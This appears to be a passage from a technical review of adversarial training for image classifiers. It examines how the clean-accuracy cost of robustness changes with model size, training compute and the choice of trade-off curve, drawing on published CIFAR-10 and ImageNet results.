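This multiple is about the same at every size, so it does not by itself make the accuracy loss shrink as networks grow. The results show how much accuracy a given network loses when its owner has enough compute for the extra training. But someone with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a large robust network, training a standard one for much longer, and training a smaller robust one on more data.

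## What changes when training compute is held equal?

Adversarial training takes more compute than standard training for a model of the same size. That extra compute could instead be used to train a larger standard model, or to train the same one for longer. Comparing models at equal training compute rather than equal size can change how much accuracy is lost to robustness, and it can reverse which of two robust networks performs better.

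### What an attack step costs

In ordinary training, each step runs a picture forward through the network and then works backward to find how every parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the whole step costs about three forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 for a TRADES step with a ten-step attack, which is where their factor of nine comes from:

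- One forward pass gives the model's answer on the unaltered picture.
- The attack costs 20. In each of its ten steps, the backward pass costs only about as much as the forward one, because the attacker needs to know how to change the picture and not the parameters.
- The update costs 6. The network processes the altered and the unaltered picture, then makes a full backward pass through both.

With *k* attack steps, TRADES training takes about (2*k* + 7)/3 times as much compute as ordinary training. Plain adversarial training updates the model only on the altered picture, so its multiple is lower, at (2*k* + 3)/3. This gives 3 for the three-step attack that Salman and colleagues used on ImageNet, and 21 for Xie and Yuille's 30-step attack. If every attack step took as much compute as a full training step, these multiples would reach their upper limits of 4 and 31.

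Debenedetti and colleagues count each backward pass as two forward passes, so ten attack steps add the equivalent of 30 forward passes to their totals. Counting each backward pass as one would add 20, so compute figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

The multiple also depends on the method. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) introduced a version of adversarial training that takes nearly the same compute as ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, saved compute on ImageNet by training in two stages, a long one on small images with a one-step attack and then a short one on full-size images with a three-step attack. Using three attack steps in both stages doubled the compute, left robust accuracy under PGD at 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.0% to 71.8%. Using full-size images throughout took four times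 the compute but raised clean accuracy to 75.5% and robust accuracy to 54.5%. So extra compute can raise or lower the clean accuracy of a robust network of fixed size, depending on how it is used.

### Four ways to match two models

| What is equal | What the standard model may do | Who would care |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Use the same network | A researcher isolating the effect of the defence, or anyone short of memory |
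| Examples seen | Train on the same number of pictures | A team with few pictures, such as labelled medical scans |
| Training compute | Use a larger network or more pictures | A laboratory with a fixed budget for one training run |
| Inference compute | Do the same arithmetic for each prediction | A company that classifies millions of pictures a day, or runs its model on a phone |

Within one family of plain classifiers, equal parameter counts nearly guarantee equal inference compute. Debenedetti and colleagues count 10.5 billion operations for WideResNet-28-10 to classify a picture and 77.6 billion for WideResNet-70-16, or about 290 per parameter in both cases.

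Models with equal training compute can use different amounts of compute at test time. Some defences use an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it, and Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, note that this multiplies inference compute by at least tens of times. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra inference compute can make vision-language models much more robust if their training lets them enforce a security specification at test time. Extra inference compute can also help standard models. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, raised a small standard network's accuracy from 93.2% to 94.0% by averaging its answers over six shifted or mirrored copies of each picture.

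Equal size and equal training compute give costs that are related in a simple way:

$$\text{cost at equal compute}=\text{cost at equal size}+\text{standard model's gain from the spare compute}$$

The last term cannot be negative if spare compute can go unused, so matching by compute can raise the accuracy cost but not lower it. The size of the increase depends on whether standard accuracy is still improving with compute. Jordan's standard networks went from 95.0% to 96.1% when training compute rose about fivefold, so a ninefold increase would add more than a point for those networks. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille saw almost no improvement in standard networks beyond 200 layers, so spare compute might add little at that size. If the gain fades as networks grow, the accuracy cost should fall more steeply with size at equal compute than at equal parameters, though this prediction seems to be untested.

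### More pictures or a larger network

Wang, Pang and colleagues published enough training runs to compare two sizes of robust network on CIFAR-10 both ways. The compute column uses a formula from Bartoldson and colleagues, who found that compute for this kind of training is very close to 7,822 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images, counting repeats.

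| Network | Passes of 50,000 pictures | Training compute (FLOPs) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 0.6 × 10¹⁹ | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 400 | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 91.98% | 65.54% |

After training on the same number of images, the larger network is 0.9 points more accurate on unaltered images. At similar compute, the smaller network is more accurate by 0.5 points on unaltered images and by 1.8 points under attack, even though it uses about a fifth less compute.

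At equal compute, both robust networks have the same reference model, the best standard model that this much compute can train, so the larger network loses more accuracy to robustness here. The comparison is imperfect because the 2,400-pass run used 20 million synthetic images and the other two used 1 million. Chance is less likely to explain the difference, since clean accuracy varied by only about 0.15 points when Wang, Pang and colleagues repeated the first run in the table five times.

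### Robust accuracy against compute

Debenedetti and colleagues asked how far compute alone could take robustness. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand GPU hours, and varied the size of the WideResNet, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of 1 million synthetic images. They then divided the range of compute into 19 bins, kept the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law:

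$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)}=50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The fit has an R² of 0.76. Doubling compute multiplies robust accuracy by 2^0.01, or about 1.007, so a model at 60% gains about 0.4 points. A tenfold increase adds 1.4 points.

These figures are imprecise because the exponent is rounded. An exponent reported as 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so doubling compute could add between 0.2 and 0.6 points. This uncertainty has a much larger effect on forecasts. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 30,000 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.015, about 5 million times with 0.01, and more than 20 trillion times with 0.005.

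The paper has no confidence intervals because repeating the runs would have cost too much. Keeping only the best model in each bin also adds uncertainty, since a bin with many runs has more chances of a lucky result. The best models differ in their training recipes, so the curve does not isolate the effect of compute.

More seriously, Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier result. They trained a WideResNet-70-16 with the published settings of Gowal and colleagues and got 59.92% robust accuracy instead of 63.58%. On their own curve, closing that gap of almost 3.7 points would take nearly 400 times as much compute, while their runs span a factor of only about 100. Some unidentified training detail therefore affected robust accuracy more than the full range of compute they tested. They take this as a sign that the methods are brittle. It also means a better implementation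 might have produced a steeper curve.

### A law for size, data and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues let the number of training pictures grow along with the network. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and the networks saw almost every picture only once. The pictures came from seven versions of image generators of differing quality, measured by FID, a score that is lower when generated pictures resemble real ones more closely. With the fitted constants, the law for the loss on test pictures is

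$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss from limited model size, and the second is the loss from limited data. The third is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data, and it is higher when the generated pictures are worse. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the law to pictures from four of the generators, and it also predicted the losses for two others well. It failed on the worst generator, which needed a more complicated formula.

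Fixing compute fixes *N* × *D*, so a larger network must see fewer images. The best split minimises the sum of the first two terms. Because the exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are nearly equal, size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, each slightly more than tripling when compute grows tenfold. Poor images change this balance. For images from the worst generator, a simpler method suggested making the network 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times as large for the same increase in compute.

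The law helps explain why the 79-million-parameter network was more robust than the earlier record-holder with 267 million. The record-holder was one of Wang, Pang and colleagues' models and saw about 100 million pictures. With the same compute, the smaller network could see about 340 million. Assuming the best generator's quality (an FID of 1.65) for both, the terms are:

| | 79 million parameters | 267 million parameters |
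|---|---|---|
| Loss due to limited size | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.082 | 0.109 |
| Floor | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Total | 0.728 | 0.733 |

Having less training data hurts the larger network more than its size helps. Using Bartoldson and colleagues' conversion from loss to accuracy, we would expect its robust accuracy to be 0.4 points lower than the smaller network's, but they observed a gap of 0.9 points.

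If inference compute matters, the network can be smaller than the compute-optimal size. A network half that size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, but it must be trained on more than twice as many images.

### Why parameters alone mislead

The smaller network did not win on ordinary pictures. Its clean accuracy was 93.11%, and the larger one's was 93.25%. That difference of 0.14 points is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, so the two are effectively tied. Adding Bartoldson and colleagues' best model gives three points for a plot:

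| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 267 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 366 million | 14 × 10²⁰ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

As parameter count increases, robust accuracy falls and then jumps. Clean accuracy hardly moves when the network more than triples in size, then rises three times as much when it grows by another 37%. The last model also had almost seven times as much training compute as the other two, which seems a simpler explanation for the gains than size starting to help only above 267 million parameters.

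A comparison can also overstate the benefit of model size if data and training length grow with it. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. Because all three increased, the record alone does not show how much of the improvement came from model size.

### Neither study fitted the clean-accuracy cost

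Both studies address whether scale helps robustness, but neither measured how the loss in clean accuracy changes with scale. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted robust accuracy and concluded that compute helps adversarial training less than it helps standard training, taking the standard-training results from earlier work. They therefore compared the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models with the clean accuracy of standard models, and left out the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained models.

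Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling law to the TRADES loss with β = 5, which adds the loss on unaltered images (the clean loss) to five times the penalty for changing an answer under attack. A model with a clean loss of 0.30 and a penalty of 0.08 has the same total, 0.70, as one with a clean loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.10. Both would sit at the same height on the fitted curve, though the second probably makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images. Converting the loss to accuracy doesn't show this difference, because the conversion predicts accuracy under attack. The ceiling near 90% that the law implies also applies to accuracy under attack.

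The published accuracies allow a partial check. Training compute rises six- to sevenfold at each step from Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, trained for 2,400 passes, to the 79-million-parameter network and then the 366-million-parameter network. All three used β = 5 and mostly synthetic images. Their clean error rates were 7.56%, 6.89% and 6.32%, so each step removed 8% to 9% of the errors.

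At equal compute, the accuracy gap between standard and robust models therefore narrowed in percentage points only if the best standard model gained less than about 0.7 points over the first step and 0.6 over the second. The ratio of robust to standard errors fell only if standard errors dropped by less than 8% to 9% per step. A series of standard models trained with matching compute would settle both questions. Jordan's standard networks improved faster than these limits, making a third fewer errors with 20 times the compute, but they used thousands of times less compute than the smallest robust network in the series, so their rate of improvement may not hold at that scale.

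### The shape of the fitted curve

A power law in accuracy has no upper limit, and a simple power law in loss has no floor above zero. The choice of formula may make little difference within the range of the data but still determine what a study predicts about larger models.

In an invented example, a robust model has clean error rates of 12%, 9% and 7.5% at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. Three kinds of curve pass within about half a percentage point of each observation. The table extends the curves to 10,000 units and assumes that a standard model would have an error rate of 3% there.

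| Curve | Predicted clean error | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in accuracy | 2.5% | −0.5 points |
| Power law in error, no floor | 4.6% | 1.6 points |
| Power law in error, floor of 6% | 6.4% | 3.4 points |

The same three measurements support a robust model that overtakes the standard one and a robust model that stays well behind it.

The choice of curve also makes exponents hard to compare. Accuracies near 100% always give small exponents, so Debenedetti and colleagues' exponent of 0.01 is weak evidence on its own that robust accuracy improves slowly. If a standard classifier halved its errors with every tenfold increase in compute, going from 90% to 95% to 97.5% accuracy, a power law fitted to its accuracy would have an exponent of only 0.017. Counting errors gives a fairer comparison. Doubling compute would remove about 19% of that classifier's errors, but only about 1%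 of the errors under attack on Debenedetti and colleagues' curve at 60% robust accuracy. This comparison still supports their pessimism about robust accuracy.

In Bartoldson and colleagues' law, the loss above the floor shrinks with an exponent of about 0.12 when compute is split optimally. Near the 79-million-parameter network, the floor makes up about three-quarters of the loss, so the total loss shrinks with an exponent of only about 0.03. Doubling compute there should add about one point of robust accuracy, more than twice the gain on Debenedetti and colleagues' curve. Part of the difference may come from the supply of fresh images, since Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic ones.

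A more recent fit has the same weakness in a plainer form. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) relates the share of successful attacks on vision models to parameter count by a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{attack success (\%)}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}N$$

The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and is negative for larger models. It averages results over random noise, masks and ordinary image damage, and it relates performance to size alone even though the models were trained with different methods. It is not evidence about the loss of clean accuracy.

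### The compute-equivalent cost

Robustness can also be priced in compute instead of accuracy. Let $F_S(a)$ be the least training compute with which a standard model reaches clean accuracy *a*. Let $F_R(a)$ be the least with which a robust model does so while also meeting a stated level of robust accuracy. The compute-equivalent cost is

$$K(a)=\frac{F_R(a)}{F_S(a)}$$

If *K* is 10, a robust model needs ten times as much compute as a standard model to match its accuracy on ordinary pictures. If no amount of compute is enough, *K* is infinite.

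An invented example shows how it can disagree with the cost in points:

| Training compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, clean accuracy | 90% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Robust model, clean accuracy | 80% | 88% | 92% | 94% |
| Clean-accuracy cost at equal compute | 10 points | 6 points | 4 points | 3 points |

The accuracy gap in percentage points shrinks at every step, but *K*, the ratio of the robust model's compute to the standard model's at the same accuracy, grows. To reach 92%, the robust model needs 100 units and the standard model about 3, so *K* is about 32. To reach 94%, they need 1,000 and 10 units, so *K* is 100. If the robust model never gets past 95%, *K* is infinite for a target of 96%.

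Because *K* compares the two models at the same accuracy, it avoids the dispute over points, shares and error ratios.

No study of image classifiers appears to report how the accuracy lost to adversarial robustness changes with model size when training compute is held equal. Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closest, with a framework for measuring how the effort of making models safe changes with size. One of its proposed measures is the capability a model loses in reaching a safety target, expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute. Canale does not measure this loss, and found no paper that directly measures how the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target grows with model size. Canale does reanalyze data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) to answer the related question of how much compute a language model needs to reach a robustness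 target while its clean accuracy stays within 2 points of its starting value.

Published CIFAR-10 results give a rough idea of the size of *K*. Without the six copies at test time, Jordan's standard networks reached 93.2% with 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and 94.4% with 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Interpolating between them, and slightly beyond, gives these estimates for Bartoldson and colleagues' robust models:

| | 79 million parameters | 366 million parameters |
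|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.11% | 93.68% |
| Compute used by the robust model | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Compute a standard model would need | about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | about 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ratio | about 600,000 | about 2.4 million |

Measured against any fixed standard model, the cost in points fell by 0.6 between these two robust models, while the ratio roughly quadrupled.

The ratios are only illustrative, because Jordan tuned the standard networks for speed while Bartoldson and colleagues were pursuing robust accuracy, so neither compute figure is necessarily the lowest possible. A more conventional standard network gives a much smaller ratio. Training a standard WideResNet-28-10 for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly 1/660 of the compute used for the 79-million-parameter robust model. The ratio also changes as training methods improve. Jordan notes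 that the best CIFAR-10 network of 2011 used 26 times as much compute as the fastest of the new networks and reached only 80.5% accuracy.

The ratio *K* also depends heavily on how robust the model must be. With a low trade-off weight, which provides very little protection, a model could match a standard model's clean accuracy using far less compute than it would need with a higher weight. A value of *K* therefore means little unless the required robust accuracy is stated with it.

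## What do whole trade-off curves show that single models do not?

A network's trade-off curve consists of the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy that a network of its size can reach. A single trained model gives at most one point on this curve. Training one robust model at each size means choosing in advance how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness, usually by using the same trade-off weight at every size. But the same weight can put a small and a large network at different places on their curves, which can hide a real difference in the accuracy lost to robustness or create a false one.

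### Two models with the same cost

In this invented example, a researcher trains a small and a large robust network with the same trade-off weight, then trains the large one twice more with lower weights:

| | Standard model, clean accuracy | Robust model, clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 95% | 82% | 50% | 13 points |
| Large network, same weight | 96% | 83% | 58% | 13 points |
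| Large network, lower weight | 96% | 87% | 52% | 9 points |
| Large network, lowest weight | 96% | 89% | 46% | 7 points |

The first two rows don't compare the networks at equal robustness, because the large network is 8 points more robust than the small one. If we ignore that difference, the accuracy loss seems not to depend on size, since both networks lose 13 points. The error ratio even rises, from 3.6 to 4.25.

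The other two rows show what the large network would lose if it only had to match the small one's 50% robust accuracy. That level lies a third of the way from 52% to 46%, so the clean accuracy should be about a third of the way from 87% to 89%:

$$C \approx 87+\frac{52-50}{52-46}\times(89-87)\approx 87.7$$

The accuracy loss is then 96 − 87.7, or about 8.3 points, and the error ratio is 3.1. At equal robustness, the accuracy loss falls by more than a third.

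Comparing models at a shared weight can also overstate how much the accuracy cost shrinks. If the large network had scored 87% clean and 45% robust at that weight, its cost would appear to drop to 9 points, but some of the drop would come from weaker protection. This could plausibly happen with wide networks, since Wu and colleagues found that wider networks' predictions are less stable under attack at a given weight.

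### Building a curve

The first step is to train the same network several times with different settings, usually different trade-off weights. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, used six weights, including zero. A weight of zero is ordinary training, so it produces a standard reference model with the same code and data. Researchers can also vary the training budget, as long as they test every model at one common budget. Salman and colleagues trained most of their ImageNet networks with fourteen budgets but listed only clean accuracies, so the robust accuracies needed for the curves are missing.

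Robust accuracy usually rises with the weight, peaks and then declines, so the range of settings has to be wide enough to include the peak. In one of Wu and colleagues' sweeps, the widest network was most robust at the highest weight they tried, so a higher weight might have made it even more robust.

The second step is to average repeated runs at each setting, and the third is to discard dominated points, meaning models that another model of the same size matches or beats on both accuracies. Wu and colleagues trained WideResNets of three widths with six TRADES weights each. Half of the 18 averaged results are dominated, mostly because the weight was too high for the network. Some are dominated only narrowly. At width 10, a weight of 15 gives 0.8 points less clean accuracy than a weight of 12, but only 0.02 points less robust accuracy, which is far less than the variation between runs. Without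 averaging, runs that scored well by chance would stay on the curve and make it look too good, especially at sizes with more runs.

The last step is to join the remaining points with straight lines. This is a cautious choice, because picking one of two models at random for each picture reaches the points between them. The expected clean accuracy is exactly on the line, and the expected robust accuracy is on or above it, because a single altered picture cannot fool the two models more often than pictures tailored to each model separately.

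All this takes a lot of computing time. Wu and colleagues report that six training runs took 72 GPU hours for their narrowest network, 120 for the middle one and 192 for the widest, for a total of 384. Three repeats would take more than 1,100. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same problem with its own trade-off setting, since each value requires training from scratch.

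Wu and colleagues found a faster way to locate the most robust point on the curve. They tuned a narrow network, recorded the ratio of its ordinary loss to its robustness penalty, and adjusted the penalty's weight while training wider networks to keep that ratio steady. For the widest network, this reached 56.46% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, compared with 56.43% from the full sweep. The method finds one comparable point at each size but not the rest of the curve.

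### Four ways to compare curves

The most direct way to answer this question is to fix a robust accuracy and read off how much clean accuracy each size loses to reach it, as in the invented example. Every size must be able to reach that level. If the small network cannot reach 58% at any weight, its loss of clean accuracy at that level is undefined.

The second method measures the large network's same advantage along the other axis. It sets a limit on the clean accuracy the owner will give up and compares the robustness available within that limit. With a limit of 13 points, the small network in the example reaches 50% robustness and the large one 58%.

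In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) used such a limit for models that work out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar picture in a database of known locations. Accuracy is the share of photographs for which the top match is correct. Before any experiments, they set the limit at five points of lost clean accuracy, then chose the most robust version of each model within it. They compared training methods rather than sizes, but the rule would work equally well for a small and a large network.

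The ARAFT method keeps the model's internal description of an attacked photograph close to the original model's description of the unaltered one. On a model called SuperVLAD, it lost 4.6 points and reached a robust score of 47.3%, which is the average accuracy at attack budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. No version of plain adversarial training stayed within the limit, so its entry was the undefended model, which scored zero.

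A clean budget applies only to the data on which researchers measure it. ARAFT's loss was within five points on the validation photographs, but on the four test sets it ranged from 1.6 to 21.1 points for SuperVLAD. Fine-tuning itself caused some of this loss. A copy of SuperVLAD fine-tuned in the same way but without adversarial photographs lost 6.5 points on one test set, Nordland. A study of model size would need such a copy at every size to separate the loss from robustness from the loss from fine-tuning.

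The third method checks whether one curve dominates another, meaning that it offers at least as much clean accuracy at every level of robustness and more at some. This requires no choice of level or limit, but it is often inconclusive. A large network can also dominate a small one even though robustness lowers its clean accuracy by more. This happens when standard models gain more clean accuracy from the increase in size than robust models do. The remedy is to subtract each robust model's clean accuracy from that of the standard model of the same size, and compare curves of this difference against robust accuracy.

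The fourth method reduces each curve to one number, usually an area. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) uses the area under the curve to compare seven ways of adapting an image model to new tasks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best had an area more than 75% above average. The study used a single model size.

A common version of this score is the hypervolume, the area of the region that a set of models dominates, measured from a reference point. The choice of reference point can determine which network scores higher. Suppose network A has two models, with clean and robust accuracies of (92, 35) and (80, 58), while network B has two with (88, 46) and (85, 52).

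| Reference point (clean, robust) | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5,060 | 4,558 |
| (70, 30) | 340 | 378 |

A has the larger area when measured from zero, but B has the larger area when measured from the lowest accuracies that somebody might accept. Percentage differences between areas also depend on the starting point.

Simpler scores have similar problems. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) averages clean and robust accuracy, which assumes that a point of each is worth the same. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (2019), an early proposal to compare architectures by whole curves, considers how much clean accuracy an architecture loses when made as robust as possible. In the invented example, if the models at the shared weight were the most robust available at each size, both networks would lose 13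 points and the large one's advantage would again disappear.

### When curves cross

The trade-off curves of networks A and B cross. If the owner needs 40% robust accuracy, A offers about 89% clean accuracy and B at most 88%. At 50%, B offers 86% and A 84%. Only A can reach 56%. If A were the small network and B the large one, with equally accurate standard versions, the cost would shrink with size at the 50% requirement and grow at the other two. No single number could describe this, so an answer would have to name the levels of robust accuracy at which the cost falls.

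The place-recognition curves cross as well. With the loss of clean accuracy limited to ten points, plain adversarial training scored 21.7% on SuperVLAD, less than half of ARAFT's score. It overtook ARAFT once it had lost 14.3 points of clean accuracy, and peaked at 56.1%. ARAFT therefore does better under a five-point limit but worse under a fifteen-point one. Kira and colleagues fixed their limit in advance, so they could not pick one to suit their method, and they published the full trade-off, which lets readers apply a different limit.

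The attack budget can also change how methods rank. At 2/255, the most robust SuperVLAD models from ARAFT and plain adversarial training were almost tied on the test sets, at 46.1% and 46.4% respectively. At 4/255, plain adversarial training led by 9.2 points, though its clean accuracy was about ten points lower.

### Sweeps at more than one size

Few studies vary the trade-off weight at several model sizes. More often, researchers tune it for one network. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), for example, chose a weight of 9 for a small ResNet.

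Wang, Chen and colleagues plotted trade-off curves for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at full, three-quarter and half width. The narrower networks were parts of the full one and shared its parameters, so they may perform worse than networks trained separately. The plots compare training methods at each width and use only one attack, seven-step PGD. At quarter width, robust accuracy was too low to be meaningful, so no loss of accuracy can be reported there for a useful level of protection.

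The sweeps by Wu and colleagues are more informative because they trained each width separately. Moving from width 1 to width 5 left no doubt, since one width-5 model beat every width-1 model on both accuracies. The comparison between widths 5 and 10 depends on how the networks are matched:

| Networks matched by | Width 5, clean accuracy | Width 10, clean accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
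| TRADES weight of 6 | 84.4% | 84.9% | 0.5 points |
| Robust accuracy of 55% | 83.4% | 84.3% | 0.9 points |
| Robust accuracy of 55.5% | 82.1% | 84.0% | 1.9 points |

The last two rows are interpolated. If standard networks of the two widths are equally accurate, the difference is also how much less accuracy the wider network loses in becoming robust. So the extra width helps more when the owner requires more robustness, which a comparison at a weight of 6 does not show.

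The 1.9-point estimate is less certain than it looks, because the width-5 curve is so flat near its peak that gaining one more point of robust accuracy would lower clean accuracy by more than four points. An error of 0.2 points in robust accuracy could move the estimate by almost a point. The loss in clean accuracy is easier to measure at levels of robust accuracy well below both networks' peaks.

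The contrast was sharper for plain adversarial training, to which Wu and colleagues also added a weight, with 1 as the usual version. At a weight of 1, the width-10 network was slightly worse than the width-5 one on both clean and robust accuracy. At a weight of 2, it was better by 1.9 points on clean accuracy and 1.7 on robust accuracy. Someone who tested only a weight of 1 could have concluded that extra width did not help.

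### One point per model on ImageNet

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) plots clean against robust accuracy for many ImageNet models in three size groups. Each point is a different model, often with its own architecture and training recipe, so joining the points in a group would not show the trade-off within any one network. In some pairs, one model has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy. Among the large models, for example, a vision transformer from earlier work had 76.6% clean and 53.5% robust accuracy, while the paper's ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, had 75.9% and 56.1%.

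Their other results contain enough to build a small version of the invented example. They trained ConvNeXt networks of different sizes at 4/255 and fine-tuned some of them at 8/255. They also tested one of the large 4/255 models at 8/255, which gives two large models to compare with a small one under the same attack budget:

| Network | Parameters | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
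|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 million | 8/255 | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 million | 8/255 | 71.7% | 33.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 million | 4/255 | 75.9% | 30.4% |

The large network is 3.1 points more accurate on ordinary pictures when both networks have the same training budget, and 7.3 points more accurate when their robust accuracy is nearly the same.

Calculating the accuracy cost from these differences also requires the clean accuracies of the standard versions. The standard networks that Singh and colleagues trained as starting points all had clean accuracies of 79.2% to 82.6%, so the large standard network can be at most 3.4 points more accurate than the small one. In that extreme case, the cost would rise by 0.3 points in the comparison at equal training budgets, but it would still fall by 3.9 points in the comparison at similar robust accuracy, about three times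 the standard error from sampling. The error ratio would also fall, from 1.51 to 1.39, so all four measures of cost agree.

This is good evidence that the larger network loses less accuracy for the same protection, though it rests on one training run per model. The two networks trained for similar lengths of time, 325 passes through the data for the small one and 250 for the large one. Training both too briefly would exaggerate the large network's lead, because the small one needs longer. When Singh and colleagues trained at 4/255 for only 50 passes, the large network led by 6.2 points of clean accuracy, but with 250 to 300 passes the lead was 3.2 points.

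### Moving along a curve after training

Some methods use one adjustable system instead of training a separate model for each trade-off. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a network that takes the trade-off weight as an extra input, so the user can change it at test time. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, changing the weight moved a single network from 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy to 97.1% clean and 37.3% robust accuracy.

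Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, instead combined two networks that others had already trained, one standard and one robust. The system averages their class probabilities, giving weight α to the robust network and 1 − α to the standard one. It first rounds the standard network's answer to complete certainty. The robust network is then sure to prevail if its top class leads its second choice by more than

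$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α at 0.8, it needs a lead of 0.25. Raising α lowers this threshold and moves the system towards the robust network's end of the curve.

The method works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack. When the robust network misclassifies an ordinary picture, its confidence is usually low, so the standard network can correct it. An attack fools the standard network, but the robust network is often confident enough in its correct answers to overrule it. MixedNUTS widens this difference in confidence with a formula with three adjustable numbers. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the robust network alone, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower.

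Bai and colleagues also compared the mixture's curve with WideResNets trained at four TRADES weights, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the mixture did better. To check whether its extra size explained this, they trained a TRADES network as large as the whole mixture. This larger network was no better than the original on either clean or robust accuracy. They attribute this to training settings that did not suit the larger network, so the result is only weak evidence that size does not help.

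Once a standard and a robust network have been trained at each size, mixing them could produce a trade-off curve for that size with little extra computation. But the curve would describe a pair of networks, so a fair comparison would count the parameters and computation of both. The two networks would also need the same training data. In the main MixedNUTS experiments, the standard network had extra data, which may account for some of the clean accuracy the mixture recovered.

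### Equally strong attacks at every size

A trade-off curve is only as reliable as the attack used to measure robustness. A weak attack overstates robustness and moves every point on the curve upwards. The model that appears to reach 50% robust accuracy is then less robust than it seems, and has higher clean accuracy than a model that truly reaches 50%. If an attack overstated the large network's robustness by 4 points in the invented example, the model at (89, 46) would appear at (89, 50), and the loss in clean accuracy at 50% robust accuracy would come out as 7 points instead of 8.3. In the extreme case, as with Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attacks, a model with almost no protection can seem robust with almost no loss in clean accuracy.

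Errors of 4 points in measured robust accuracy are realistic. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports about 56% robust accuracy for small CIFAR-10 networks under a 20-step PGD attack, but about 51% under AutoAttack. Even the less compute-intensive attack that Singh and colleagues used for some of their plots gives results that differ from full AutoAttack by one or two points.

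If the error were the same at every size, it would do less harm to a trend. But the same attack can be less effective against some sizes than others. Wu and colleagues tested their networks with PGD and with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. These are the results at a TRADES weight of 6:

| Width | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under FAB | Difference |
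|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.92% | 44.31% | 3.61 points |
| 5 | 54.50% | 52.13% | 2.37 points |
| 10 | 54.23% | 52.68% | 1.55 points |

PGD overestimates robust accuracy most for the narrowest network. Going from width 1 to width 10 adds 6.3 points of robust accuracy when measured with PGD, but 8.4 when measured with FAB. Width 5 also scores higher than width 10 under PGD, while width 10 scores highest under FAB and the two other attacks that Wu and colleagues tried. Matching these networks by PGD accuracy would therefore overestimate the narrow one's robustness and underestimate any reduction in the accuracy lost to robustness as networks widen.

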